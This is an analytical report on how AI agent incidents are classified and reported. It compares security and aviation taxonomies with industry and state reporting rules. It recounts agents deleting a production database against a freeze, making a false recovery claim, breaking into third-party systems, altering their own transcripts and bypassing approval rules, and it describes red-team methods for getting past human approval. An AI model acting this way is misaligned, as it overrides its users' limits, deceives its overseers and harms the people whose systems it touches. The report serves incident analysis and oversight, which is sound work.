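Whether a breach counts as misuse or error depends on intent. Verizon lists convenience as a motive in 60% of the breaches it classifies as privilege misuse. In its example, an employee who wants to work from home emails company data to a personal account. The employee means no harm but knowingly breaks a rule. If the employee had sent the data to a wrong address by mistake, the breach would be an error. An investigator can ask the employee whether the act was deliberate and compare the answer with what the employee did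 next.

An agent's answer to questions about an incident is only another output. Its motive is no easier to fill in, although VERIS's *Actor Variables* (2014) includes the value "Not Applicable (unintentional action)". Choosing that value for every agent would assume that no agent acts intentionally, and it would group an agent that planned a forbidden step with one whose command misfired.

A functional rule could separate those two cases. The analyst would code *misuse* if the restriction was among the model's inputs and the agent's recorded plan included the forbidden step. The analyst would code *error* if the restriction never reached the model, or if the command did something other than what the plan described. If no trace is available, the analyst would leave the choice open. This rule is an addition to VERIS, and it relies on the agent's written reasoning, which is weak evidence, but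 two analysts could check the facts it depends on. The choice of code matters because Verizon's recommendations for errors include training employees, which would do little to stop an agent, and because any comparison based on ATT&CK would leave out an event coded as an error.

Companies often give agents broad access on purpose, or because the product comes that way. VERIS does not count this as an error, even if it later proves unwise. Replit's use of a single database for development and production may have been such a choice. A VERIS record could then include the deletion but omit the decision that made it possible, even though that decision is what another company could most easily change.

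VERIS also has no way to record the order of actions, though its maintainers are considering this for version 2.0. In OpenAI's test, the agents first used a shared package store for messages nobody had approved and later broke into Hugging Face. A VERIS record of the whole chain could list misuse and hacking but could not show that one led to the other.

### Risk lists made for agents

CWE combined several earlier efforts years after CVE began in 1999, and Cattell and colleagues expect that AI could get a shared list of failures in the same way. Several candidate lists already exist for agents. OWASP (2025), a community that publishes lists of software security risks, released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. Its entries include poisoned memory, insecure communication between agents, failures that spread from one system to the next, and "Rogue Agents", which is tenth.

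Apart from objections to the word "rogue", the tenth entry is hard to apply because summaries of it disagree about whether an attacker must be involved. OWASP's announcement associates it with "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action" and gives the "Replit meltdown" as its example. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes compromised or misaligned agents that act maliciously while appearing legitimate. Auth0, a company that sells login software, mentions only compromised agents, which would exclude the Replit case because nobody had compromised the agent. OWASP's wording covers the case but also mentions "concealment", for which the public evidence is a false statement about recovery and a vague first message.

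Kumar and colleagues found at least one OWASP code for each of the 451 registry records within the list's scope. The remaining 36 records concerned systems other than software agents. The codes overlap, and some were assigned by fixed rules, so the team does not use them to compare how common or harmful the risks are. OWASP designed the list to help people anticipate risks, and a risk category does not indicate whether anything happened.

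Microsoft's AI red team attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses. Its *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, by Bryan, Severi and colleagues, sorts 27 failure modes in two ways.

| | Safety | Security |
|---|---|---|
| Novel | 4 modes, such as an organisation losing knowledge because it relies on agents | 6 modes, such as one agent impersonating another |
| Existing | 7 modes, such as misinterpretation of instructions | 10 modes, such as incorrect permissions, excessive agency and bypassing human approval |

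A failure is "novel" if it occurs only in agents, even if the example is old. "Existing" failures also occur in other AI systems but matter more when the system can act. A security failure is a loss of the agentic system's confidentiality, availability or integrity, while a safety failure usually harms users or society.

When an agent deletes a customer's records with no attacker involved, the incident could be classed as a safety or a security failure. The harm to the customer suggests safety. But if the database counts as part of the agentic system, its loss is also a loss of availability, which is a security failure. The likely causes also fall under both categories, with misinterpretation of instructions under safety and incorrect permissions and excessive agency under security. An editor should allow both labels, because a single label would omit either the model's mistake or the access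 that made it harmful.

Bryan and colleagues also list effects separately. One is "agent misalignment", in which an agent pursues a purpose that its user or creator did not want. Either faulty data or an attack can cause it. An editor could therefore record the misalignment on the first day and add the cause when an investigation finds it.

The second version, in Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026), adds seven modes from twelve months of red-team work:

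- malicious plugins, tools or templates in an agent's supply chain;
- goal hijacking;
- an agent that gains privileges by making false claims to another agent;
- instructions hidden in images or on screens;
- misleading material planted early in a long session;
- abuse of the protocols that connect models to tools;
- disclosure of an agent's internal design.

Six of the seven modes involve an adversary or a compromised agent, and the other gives an attacker useful information, as one would expect from a year of staged attacks. For an agent that does damage by itself, an analyst therefore has only the 2025 modes.

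Microsoft's red team got past human approval more consistently than it exploited any other failure, in part by wearing people down with requests and by splitting a harmful action into harmless-looking steps. Microsoft recommends generating approval prompts from the underlying tool calls rather than from the agent's own description. When an incident report records that a person "approved" an action, it should likewise include the text that person saw and the command that followed.

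### Goal drift and goal hijacking

Cisco, which makes networking and security products, presents a taxonomy in *Evolving With Agentic Risk* with one branch for *goal hijacking*, in which outside instructions redirect the agent, and another for "agentic autonomy failures", which happen without an attacker. The second branch has three parts. In *excessive agency*, the agent exceeds its authority. In *goal drift*, it adopts a materially different objective without an identifiable external instruction. In *reward hacking*, it pursues the appearance of success. Cisco classifies the Replit deletion as excessive agency and the break-in at Hugging Face as reward hacking combined with excessive agency.

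In both goal drift and goal hijacking, an agent works towards something it was not asked to do, so the two can look identical from outside. Cisco distinguishes them by the source of the new goal. The event is hijacking if the goal came from a user, an attacker, a tool's response or a poisoned document. An analyst can apply this test without deciding what the agent intended.

Suppose a company asks an agent to remove duplicates from a customer list, and the agent starts emailing the customers a discount offer. To classify this as hijacking, an investigator would look for text that called for the emails and reached the agent before its behaviour changed, such as a sentence in one customer's address field. The case would be stronger if the agent's later steps repeated wording from that text. The best evidence would be reruns in which removing the sentence stops the emails and restoring it brings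 them back.

To identify goal drift, an investigator needs everything that entered the model: the developer's standing instructions, the user's messages, files, tool descriptions and responses, stored memory, and messages from other agents. If none of it called for the emails and the agent's plan had changed from tidying the list to selling, drift is the better label. It would be further supported if reruns on clean data sometimes produced the same change. If the agent had sent the emails only to check which addresses still worked, its goal would be unchanged, and the incident would fall under Cisco's category of excessive agency.

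If the trace is incomplete, this test can misclassify a hijacking as goal drift, but not the reverse. Microsoft's red team found that a single successful injection can plant an instruction in an agent's memory, which the agent then follows in later sessions. An investigator who has only the last session would find no outside instruction and might record drift. Investigators also find no instruction when someone has deleted the logs, so they will tend to record badly documented attacks as goal drift. A third value, "source unknown", would prevent this. The distinction matters because filtering untrusted text can stop a hijacking but does nothing for an agent that drifts without outside instructions.

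The Hugging Face break-in is also hard to classify because the label may depend on whether it describes the group of agents or a single agent. No outside attacker directed the group, which supports Cisco's classification. But many agents joined after reading other agents' messages in the package store. Each of them received its new direction in a tool's response, which is on Cisco's list of hijacking sources. The same event could therefore be an autonomy failure for the group and a hijacking for some of its members, so an analyst has to state whether the label describes the group or an individual agent.

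Companies also define "goal hijacking" differently. Cisco now uses the term for both prompt injection (planting instructions in text that a model reads) and jailbreaks, because researchers often disagreed about which was which. Microsoft uses it more narrowly, for instructions that seem to fit the task but silently change the agent's final goal without fully compromising the agent. Combining incidents labeled under the two definitions would therefore count different kinds of incidents as one.

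Cisco's rule for reversed damage deserves wider use. If somebody verifies that a rollback has fully restored the intended state, the label based on the outcome may be removed, but the breach of authorisation stays in the incident record. In Lemkin's case, recovering the data would change the entry for harm but not the entry for the broken freeze. A user's intervention does not count as the agent correcting itself.

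### Flaws and the FLARE-AI form

The agents' failures in these cases were often not vulnerabilities. Cattell and colleagues proposed a broader term, *flaw*, which they define as unexpected model behaviour "outside of the defined intent and scope of the model design". A flaw does not require an attacker, so biased output can be one. Because the definition depends on somebody having written down the intent and scope, they also propose longer documentation for each model. They add that users expect some mistakes from machine learning. One misfiled email is hardly worth reporting, but some failures are unacceptable even once, and deleting a production database against an instruction would surely be one of them.

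*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allow the violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. Including implicit policies makes it easier to report an agent whose maker published no clear statement of scope, but it also leads to arguments about what was implicit. The paper's definition of an incident also includes real-world events that resulted only in a policy violation. If an agent read a forbidden file and did nothing with it, that would count as an incident under this definition, but the OECD's definition would require one of its listed harms.

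FLARE-AI is an open-source reporting form, which they published in June 2026. They first surveyed 12 existing systems, whose forms ranged from 7 fields to 53, and consulted 49 experts at 32 organisations. People who report problems wanted short forms, and the companies that receive the reports wanted detail. The form deals with this by requiring only six fields out of as many as 30 and by choosing later questions from the answers to three early ones:

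1. Has the flaw already caused harm?
2. Could someone with bad intent use it?
3. Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

A "yes" to the third question stops the normal submission and directs the reporter to the proper authorities, since possessing such material can be a crime. The answers to the first two questions determine whether the report is classed as an incident, a hazard, a vulnerability or a security concern.

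The second question is about what an attacker could do, so a reporter could reasonably answer "yes" for almost any agent with access to valuable data. The answer does not record whether an attacker was present, which Cisco's distinction and much of VERIS depend on. A separate question about what set off the event would fix this.

The form is better at identifying the system. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need the model, its version and the product the user reached it through, while most existing forms ask only for the model's name. FLARE-AI produces a machine-readable report and can send it to several recipients at once. When a reporter tags a model, the software adds that model's developer to the list. A reporter who tagged the underlying model in a report on the Replit deletion could have sent it to Anthropic as well as Replit. The format is also compatible with CVE and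 CWE, so a security team could transfer a report that turns out to describe a conventional vulnerability.

Several of the organisations consulted have committed to receiving reports this way. Longpre and colleagues tested early versions of the form with security researchers, who used them to report real flaws and pointed out unclear terms and missing "unknown" options. They have not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs. The form does not produce submissions for particular regulators, so a company with a legal duty to report would still have to file separately.

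## What aviation and safety engineering record

To choose between "misuse" and "error" in VERIS, an analyst has to judge intent before the record is complete. Aviation investigators can usually postpone that judgment. They first record the type of event, using categories that stay correct whatever the cause turns out to be, and record explanations in separate fields. Engineers who study other hazardous systems can also describe an unsafe action or a failed safeguard without assuming a motive.

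### The event before its explanation

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, and the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), a group of government officials and industry leaders, share a list of 36 categories for accidents and incidents. Their *Aviation Occurrence Categories* (2017) defines a runway incursion as the "incorrect presence" of a plane, vehicle or pedestrian in the protected area where aircraft land and take off. The definition leaves out fault, intent and whether anything collided. According to a note in *Runway Incursion*, an aviation reference page, the pilot may have failed to follow a valid clearance (permission from air traffic control) or may have correctly followed one that was wrong.

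Investigators add causes and consequences as further codes, because one occurrence can have several. They add the navigation error code if the crew took a wrong turn, or the air traffic management code if the controller made the mistake. The *ADREP Taxonomy*, part of ICAO's wider reporting system, similarly has separate lists for descriptive factors, explanatory factors, type of occurrence and level of injury.

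Some aviation categories depend on intent. An "abrupt maneuver" has to be intentional, and hijackings, sabotage and suicides fall under the security category. But an intentional action is not necessarily a fault. Investigators code a runway excursion when an aircraft leaves the runway, whether or not the crew meant it to, and CAST/ICAO give the example of a crew that steers off the runway to avoid a collision.

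A similar category for agents might be *boundary incursion*, meaning the incorrect presence of an agent in a file, account or system outside the area cleared for its task. Suppose an agent with permission to work on a test server runs a command on the live one. An editor could record a boundary incursion on the first day. The editor would later add a code for access management if an administrator had given the agent the wrong server address, and a code for data loss if the command had erased records. In the Hugging Face case, a boundary incursion recorded on 16 July would have stayed correct after the unknown attacker turned out to be a developer's test and after investigators revised their account of the agents' purpose.

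Such a list can start small. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) includes a category only for events that people commonly report or that are uncommon but important. According to ATSB's *Occurrence category taxonomy and terminology*, a relatively simple coding scheme greatly improves the quality of the data. Editors can split a category later if they have kept the original descriptions. For example, investigators once coded bird strikes as "other", and when bird strikes got their own category, CAST/ICAO suggested that users update their old records.

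### Voluntary reports to NASA

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance and descended too early. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, therefore asked NASA to run a reporting system, because NASA does not investigate accidents or punish pilots. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976 and has received more than 2.3 million reports.

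Reporting is voluntary and open to anyone, including pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen each report within five working days. They combine reports about the same event, issue an alert if the hazard is urgent, and may phone the reporter to clarify a detail. They then remove everything that could identify the people involved, return the part of the form with the reporter's name on it as a receipt, and destroy the original.

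The reporter also gets limited immunity. Under FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the regulator can still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend a licence if four conditions hold:

- the violation was "inadvertent and not deliberate";
- it involved no crime, no accident and no lack of qualification or competence;
- the FAA has not found the person in violation in the previous five years;
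- the person sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they became aware of it or should have.

Reports of accidents and crimes get neither immunity nor confidentiality, and NASA forwards them to the authorities with the names attached.

Intent therefore matters in aviation when deciding on a penalty, but even then it can be hard to classify. Shackelford's *Proving inadvertence to support an ASRP waiver of sanction*, an article from a law firm, describes a case in which the US accident board upheld a ruling that a pilot's conduct was neither deliberate nor inadvertent. If a court with a living witness can reach that conclusion, a database editor with only a news story about an agent should not have to choose between the two words.

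A record in NASA's *Runway Incursions* (2008) describes an incident in detail without assigning intent. In March 2008 the captain of a Boeing 757 in Mexico City was instructed to stop short of a runway. A note in his flight plan warned that the stop line was "poorly marked". He never saw the line, and when he stopped, another 757 was landing about 50 feet to the side of his aircraft. The analysts coded a runway incursion, a ground conflict and "Non Adherence : Clearance", and listed the airport, the chart and the crew's performance as problem areas. "Non-adherence" means that the aircraft did not follow an instruction. It does not specify whether the captain ignored the instruction, misheard it or could not see the line. The term would also suit an agent that changes files during a freeze. Analysts could then list the access settings, the documentation and the model as possible problem areas.

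NASA warns users of this data that the existence of reports on a topic "cannot, therefore, be used to infer the prevalence of that problem", because people choose whether to report. Near collisions may seem more common in one region only because pilots there know the reporting system better. The number of reports does provide a lower bound. If 881 people reported that an aircraft had strayed from its track (NASA's hypothetical figure), then at least 881 such events probably occurred. This holds only if the reports are true and describe different events, and *ASRS Database Online* states that NASA does not verify them. A count from the public database will be lower still, since under 20% of reports enter it, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*. The FAA advises against using the reports to measure distributions or trends but recommends them for finding hazards.

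Researchers need a second source besides incident reports to estimate how common an event is. Wei and Heim cite a study of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft, which estimated that 91% reached the FAA's reporting systems. Nobody has a comparable figure for agents, so a rise in reported deletions could mean more deletions, more agents or more willingness to report.

Copying NASA's system for agents would make it hard to keep developers anonymous. Until 1995 the published records omitted the aircraft's make and model, which the FAA now includes. The equivalent for agents is the product and model version, which is the information other customers need most. But only a few companies build the leading models, so a record that names the model also identifies its developer. The system could still protect the user or engineer who reported the event, who is one of millions. SAFE, a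 2026 proposal for reporting agent incidents, borrows from NASA's system but, as the software vendor TinyFish points out, has neither an independent body to hold the data nor any immunity for reporters.

### Errors, violations and the coders who tell them apart

NASA's problem areas give only a rough idea of causes. The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann published in 2000, sorts causes into four levels. The table applies these levels to the cloud outage in which Amazon's agent Kiro inherited an engineer's access and bypassed a two-person approval rule.

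| Level | What it covers | Question about Kiro |
|---|---|---|
| Organisational influences | Resources, policies and company processes | Why did company policy let an agent inherit an engineer's access? |
| Unsafe supervision | Poor planning, or known problems that nobody corrected | Who gave the agent this task, and with what limits? |
| Preconditions for unsafe acts | The surroundings and the operator's condition | Could the approval rule be bypassed by anyone with that access? |
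| Unsafe acts | What the operator did | Which command took the service down? |

HFACS divides unsafe acts into errors and violations. An error is an action that fails to achieve what the operator intended because of a skill lapse, a poor decision or a misperception. A violation is a deliberate departure from the rules. *Routine* violations are habitual, and the people in charge tolerate them, as when drivers go slightly over the speed limit. *Exceptional* violations are isolated acts that nobody condones.

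Published studies disagree about how consistently people apply these categories. Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell (2015), in *Evaluating the Reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* (HFACS), reviewed 14 papers and found that most reported acceptable agreement, with better results after more training. Two of the three had created the system. In a later letter to the editor, the reviewers described the results as "some acceptable, others not". They added that researchers had typically used HFACS after an investigation, to sort causes that others had already identified.

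In *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*, Ergai, Cohen and colleagues (2016) had 125 safety professionals classify 95 causes from real events, five for each of the system's 19 categories. They concluded that HFACS is reliable. The participants had just attended a two-day workshop and received each cause separately, which makes the coder's job much easier. The result supports the definitions, but doesn't show that two people would extract the same causes from one messy account. *Coding ATC incident data using HFACS*, a study of a working military air traffic control organisation, found low agreement on the categories, both among controllers and among human factors specialists. Editors of AI incident databases mostly work from press reports, so their task is closer to the second study's than to the first's.

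"Violation" only partly fits an agent. An investigator can check from a trace whether an instruction was in force, whether it was among the model's inputs and whether the agent acted against it. The word "wilful" adds a claim about the agent's mind that the trace can't confirm. "Wilful" also suggests the wrong remedy. A company disciplines a pilot who knowingly breaks a rule, partly to deter other pilots, but it has to retrain an agent or take away its access. NASA's term "non-adherence" covers the facts an investigator can check without making a claim about will.

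The distinction between routine and exceptional is worth keeping because it can be drawn without any claim about intent. A developer can rerun the same task a hundred times and count how often the agent departs from the instruction, which no airline can do with a pilot. If the agent edits frozen files in 40 of the runs and the company has left it in service, the behaviour is routine, because it is habitual and the people in charge tolerate it. If it happens only once, the investigator should look for something unusual in that session.

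### Four kinds of unsafe control action

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), developed by Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, starts with how a system is controlled, whereas HFACS starts with people and works outwards to the conditions around them. An analyst using STPA draws the system as a set of controllers that send commands and receive feedback. In a car, the driver and the brake computer are both controllers. In a system with an agent, the controllers include the user, the model, the software that runs the model's commands and the administrator who sets its permissions.

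The analyst then considers four ways each command could lead to a hazard, which in STPA means a system state that will cause a loss under bad enough conditions. The examples below concern an agent that moves old files from a shared drive to an archive and deletes the originals. The hazard is that no usable copy of a needed file remains, or that staff can't reach or save their work.

| Type | Example |
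|---|---|
| A needed action is not given | The agent does not copy a file before a scheduled cleanup erases the drive |
| An action is given when it is unsafe | The agent deletes a folder that the user has told it to keep |
| An action comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The agent deletes the originals before it checks that the copies open |
| An action lasts too long or stops too soon | The agent stops copying halfway through a large file, or keeps the drive locked after the job so that nobody can save to it |

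Duration applies only to actions that continue over time, such as copying, locking or repeating a command in a loop. Deleting one file is a single command, so the analyst would leave the last row empty.

A complete entry identifies the controller, the type, the action, the circumstances and the hazard. "The agent deleted the project folder while an instruction to keep it was in force, which left no copy" has all five. The table also covers omissions. Reports about agents easily miss these because a trace records the commands an agent gave, not the ones it should have given.

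Next the analyst asks why the controller would act this way. STPA uses the term *process model* for a controller's picture of the system it controls. An investigator can check much of an agent's process model in the trace. If a tool reported that a copy had succeeded when it had failed, the agent's inputs were wrong about the archive, and deleting the originals was the correct next step given that information. In that case, the tool needs fixing. STPA also distinguishes an unsafe command from a safe one that has no effect. The user who told an agent to stop deleting her email gave the right command, and the fault lay somewhere between her phone and the agent.

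Engineers mostly use STPA to find hazards before an accident, and Leveson has a companion method for investigations. Both are harder to apply to agents than to brake systems, because a brake computer has a handful of commands, whereas an agent with command-line access has a practically unlimited number. Analysts can group these commands into reading, writing, deleting, sending and running, but the groups are too coarse to cover every dangerous case. Analysts also have to think of the hazard beforehand. A team that listed only lost files and leaked data would probably have missed the agents at OpenAI that used a store of software packages as a message board.

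### From "human error" to "model error"

Safety researchers such as Sidney Dekker and David Woods have long argued that "human error" should be the starting point of an investigation, not its conclusion, because people's mistakes usually make sense given what they could see and what their organisation asked of them. An inquiry that stops at the pilot also produces a weak remedy, since a replacement pilot would use the same chart. The crash near Dulles supports their argument. "Pilot error" would have been accurate, since the TWA crew misunderstood the clearance, but another crew had misunderstood it in the same way, which pointed to the clearance and the procedure around it.

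"Model error" can end an inquiry just as early. Ezell and colleagues, who study the causes of agents' errors, describe an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering. A report that stopped at "the model gave flattering answers" would have been accurate but useless. OpenAI looked further, but even it could only hypothesize that several changes to training, each of which had seemed beneficial by itself, had together caused the problem.

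The comparison has a limit, because a fault in a model can be a real finding, as a pilot's lapse seldom is. If investigators give the model a clear instruction, accurate feedback and narrow access, and it still deletes the protected folder in many reruns, they have found a property of the product that affects every customer, and another investigator can repeat the test. The label "model error" is premature when it rests on one session whose inputs nobody has examined.

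The opposite label can also end an inquiry. A developer has a reason to blame the customer's "misconfiguration", as does a customer who gave an agent unrestricted access to blame the model. A report can guard against both by requiring one entry for the model and another for its surroundings, even if one of them reads "not examined".

### Severity when nobody is hurt

The International Nuclear Event Scale (INES) rates the severity of events and does not classify their causes. The International Atomic Energy Agency and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency introduced it in 1990 so that officials could explain events to the public quickly. The scale runs from level 1, an anomaly, to level 7, a major accident, and each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below. Events without safety significance get level 0. Officials rate an event's effects in three areas and use the highest resulting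 rating.

| Area | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| People and the environment | Radiation doses to people and releases outside the site | Chernobyl, 1986: level 7 |
| Barriers and control | Damage or contamination inside the plant | Three Mile Island, 1979: level 5, with severe damage to the reactor core but a small release |
| Defence in depth | Safety measures that failed, even if nothing escaped | Vandellós, Spain, 1989: level 3, after a fire disabled safety systems |

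The fire at Vandellós released no radiation, and nobody there received a harmful dose. The event still ranked at level 3, "serious incident", because too few working protections were left. Weakened defence in depth alone can't raise an event above that level, so close calls always rank below disasters.

For agents, this would correct a weakness in scales that measure only harm. On the OECD's severity criterion, for example, a near miss counts as a hazard and so starts at the bottom, however narrow the escape. Suppose two agents each try to delete a company's customer database without permission. The first fails because it has read-only access. The second fails because a password happened to expire that morning, and the company has no backup. Neither company loses anything, but an INES-style scale would rank the second event higher because no designed protection was left.

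An editor could therefore rate harm to outside parties, damage within the organisation's own systems, and failed safeguards, then publish all three ratings and note which is highest. Safeguards would be hard to rate at first. Nuclear officials know which protections a plant should have and how bad its worst accident could be, but for most agent incidents an editor cannot tell from the public record how the safeguards performed. Marking those "unrated" would be more accurate than giving them a zero, which would imply that every protection had worked.

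### Where the analogies fail

One pilot's slip is weak evidence about other pilots, but every copy of a model has the same faults, so one good report may justify a change for all customers, and a thousand reports may all describe the same fault. Copies can also act together. Aviation's methods rely on an investigator following the decisions of a few crews and controllers one by one, but the attack on Hugging Face involved hundreds of agents. Recording the number of events and the number of agents in separate fields would at least keep readers from confusing the two.

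A report about a Boeing 757 stays useful for years because the next 757 is nearly the same aircraft. But a developer can change the model behind an AI product overnight without changing the product's name, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. By the time an editor publishes a lesson, it may concern a version that nobody can use or test any more. Aviation's records also track the operator's history, and the FAA's immunity depends on five years without a violation. An agent's history would have to be tied to its version number, which many public accounts of incidents leave out.

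*Unclear operating limits.* "Incorrect presence" on a runway is meaningful because an authority has drawn the protected area, published it and painted a line on the ground. The line in Mexico City was badly marked, but it existed. An agent's limit may be one sentence in a long conversation, or something the user assumed and never wrote down. Ezell and colleagues note that "produce a concise summary" leaves room for interpretation, while "produce a three-sentence summary" does not. A request to "clean up the project" leaves far more. An editor who records a boundary incursion in such a case is partly deciding where the boundary was. The entry should quote the instruction or permission that set the limit, or record as a separate finding that there was none.

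## Which agent incidents must be reported

Pilots report to NASA voluntarily, partly because a report can spare them a penalty. A mandatory system needs a trigger, which is the wording that defines the events a company must report. Triggers for AI agents can depend on the harm that followed, on what the system did, or on what it seemed to be trying to do. The choice of trigger matters most when the conduct is alarming but does almost no damage, as when an Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false murder tip in July 2026.

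### The SAFE draft

The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) is a proposed system for companies to share reports of AI agents' security failures. The Open Secure AI Alliance proposed it when the alliance was a week old and had more than 120 members, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) opened the draft for public comment on 4 August and lists Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat among its contributors.

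According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would agree to report an incident in which an AI system:

- accesses or exploits a third party's system without authorisation;
- breaches confidential information;
- continues probing a production target after its operator suspects that the activity is unauthorised.

They would also report certain near misses. All three events concern security, so none would cover the case in which Replit's agent deleted a customer's data, because the agent used access it legitimately had and leaked nothing.

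Members would have to preserve prompts, agent traces, tool calls, identities, permissions and credentials. These records would fill some of the worst gaps in public databases, such as the Agent Incident Registry's empty field for tool access. Justin Boitano, a vice president at Nvidia, compared the software around an agent to an aircraft's flight recorder. That comparison holds only if the agent can't edit the recording. Some of OpenAI's agents altered entries in their transcripts during the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

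| Step | Deadline in the draft |
|---|---|
| Notify affected organisations | As soon as possible |
| Notify customers of a credible data exposure | 72 hours |
| Send SAFE a first, confidential report | Four business days |
| Publish a preliminary factual report, when appropriate | 30 days |
| Provide an update on repairs | 90 days |

Under the draft, intent "does not determine whether an event is reportable." A belief that the environment was simulated "may explain an incident", but the member must still report it.

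This rule applies to a mistake that Anthropic reported from its own cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic told Claude in its prompts that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner, Claude did have access, and when its search led to real systems, it treated them as part of the exercise. If this false belief had excused the event, the owners of those systems would have had no right to a report of the intrusion. Under SAFE, the belief is recorded as an explanation but does not change the type of event, much as aviation coders treat a faulty clearance.

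One trigger still depends on a state of mind, because continued probing becomes reportable only once the human operator suspects that it is unauthorised. Investigators can check alerts and staff messages for signs of suspicion, but an operator who never reads the logs may never suspect anything. A safer wording would also cover what the operator should have noticed, as the FAA's rule does for pilots.

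SAFE is not yet binding. The Linux Foundation presented it as a starting point for discussion. Government agencies could join only as "non-controlling observers". Cybersecurity Dive points out that OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models caused the incidents that prompted the draft, do not belong to the alliance.

Axios also notes that the draft has no safe harbour, meaning no legal protection for companies that disclose damaging details about themselves. This is a serious weakness, because a company would have four business days to write down what went wrong, with no assurance that a regulator or plaintiff could not later use the document against it. Julien Soriano of Nvidia told Axios that there had been "very little pushback", but Nvidia helped write the draft. An industry group also can't grant immunity by itself, whereas the FAA can offer it to pilots because it imposes the penalties.

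### Serious incidents in the EU

The European Union's AI Act uses the term "serious incident", which covers four outcomes:

- death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- "infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights";
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) observe in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that all of these require harm to have occurred, with a partial exception for fundamental rights, where breaching a legal obligation may be enough. An agent that broke into a hospital's network and left without taking or altering anything would therefore probably not have caused a serious incident, although it would have met SAFE's test as soon as it got in.

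Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have had to report serious incidents since 2 August 2025. A code of practice published in July 2025 sets out how its signatories should identify and reduce such risks, partly by reporting incidents. The European Commission's September 2025 draft guidance on serious incidents covers a separate reporting duty for providers of high-risk systems, such as systems that screen job applicants.

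Gomez and colleagues argue that parts of the definition are too vague for a developer to apply. Before the clause on fundamental rights can trigger a report, someone has to list all the relevant obligations, decide what would infringe each one, and work out what an infringement would look like in the developer's data. Applying the term "serious harm" to health requires a measurable threshold, which developers do not have.

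### Critical safety incidents in California and New York

California's law has been in force since January 2026. It applies to "frontier models", those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Under California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a "critical safety incident" is any of the following:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or changing or copying them, if it "results in death or bodily injury";
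- harm from the "materialization of a catastrophic risk";
- "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury";
- a frontier model's use of "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring".

The law does not define loss of control, but whatever the phrase means, the clause covers only events in which somebody died or was injured. Even if OpenAI lost control of its agents as often as California's attorney general alleges, it would have had to report only those events under this clause.

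A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, a model evading its developer's or user's control, or conduct without meaningful human oversight that is either a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human". Such crimes usually require a guilty state of mind, so a company applying the clause to an agent has to either imagine one or ignore that requirement, and the law does not specify which.

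Only the clause on deceptive techniques can apply when no harm has occurred. The behaviour must occur outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" and must show "materially increased catastrophic risk". The clause also depends on apparent purpose, because the model has to use deception "to subvert" controls. A company that wants to avoid reporting could argue that nobody can prove what its model was trying to do. A functional reading would be easier to apply, because two engineers with the trace could check whether the model gave its developer false information or altered a log, and whether this helped it get past a control.

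New York's version is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, report that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final amendment on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amending bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats the four-part definition in California's law word for word.

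California gives a developer 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York allows 72 hours from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to form a "reasonable belief" that one has. The "reasonable belief" trigger prevents a developer from extending the deadline by delaying its determination. Both states shorten the limit to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

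A report in either state must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the model was in internal use. It need not include what the agent could access or what instructions it had. Both states exempt the reports from disclosure laws, so the public will not see them. New York will publish anonymised, aggregated information every year starting in 2028.

| Trigger | Harm required | Model's conduct | Apparent purpose |
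|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE: unauthorised access to a third party's system | No | Yes | No |
| SAFE: breach of confidential information | Exposure of the information | Yes | No |
| SAFE: continued probing | No | Yes, once the operator is suspicious | No |
| EU: serious incident | Yes, with a partial exception for fundamental rights | Only as a cause | No |
| California and New York: access to weights | Death or injury | No | No |
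| California and New York: catastrophic risk | Yes, on a very large scale | Yes | Sometimes, through the comparison with human crimes |
| California and New York: loss of control | Death or injury | Yes | No |
| California and New York: deceptive techniques | No, but catastrophic risk must have increased | Yes | Yes |

### The false tip to Philadelphia police

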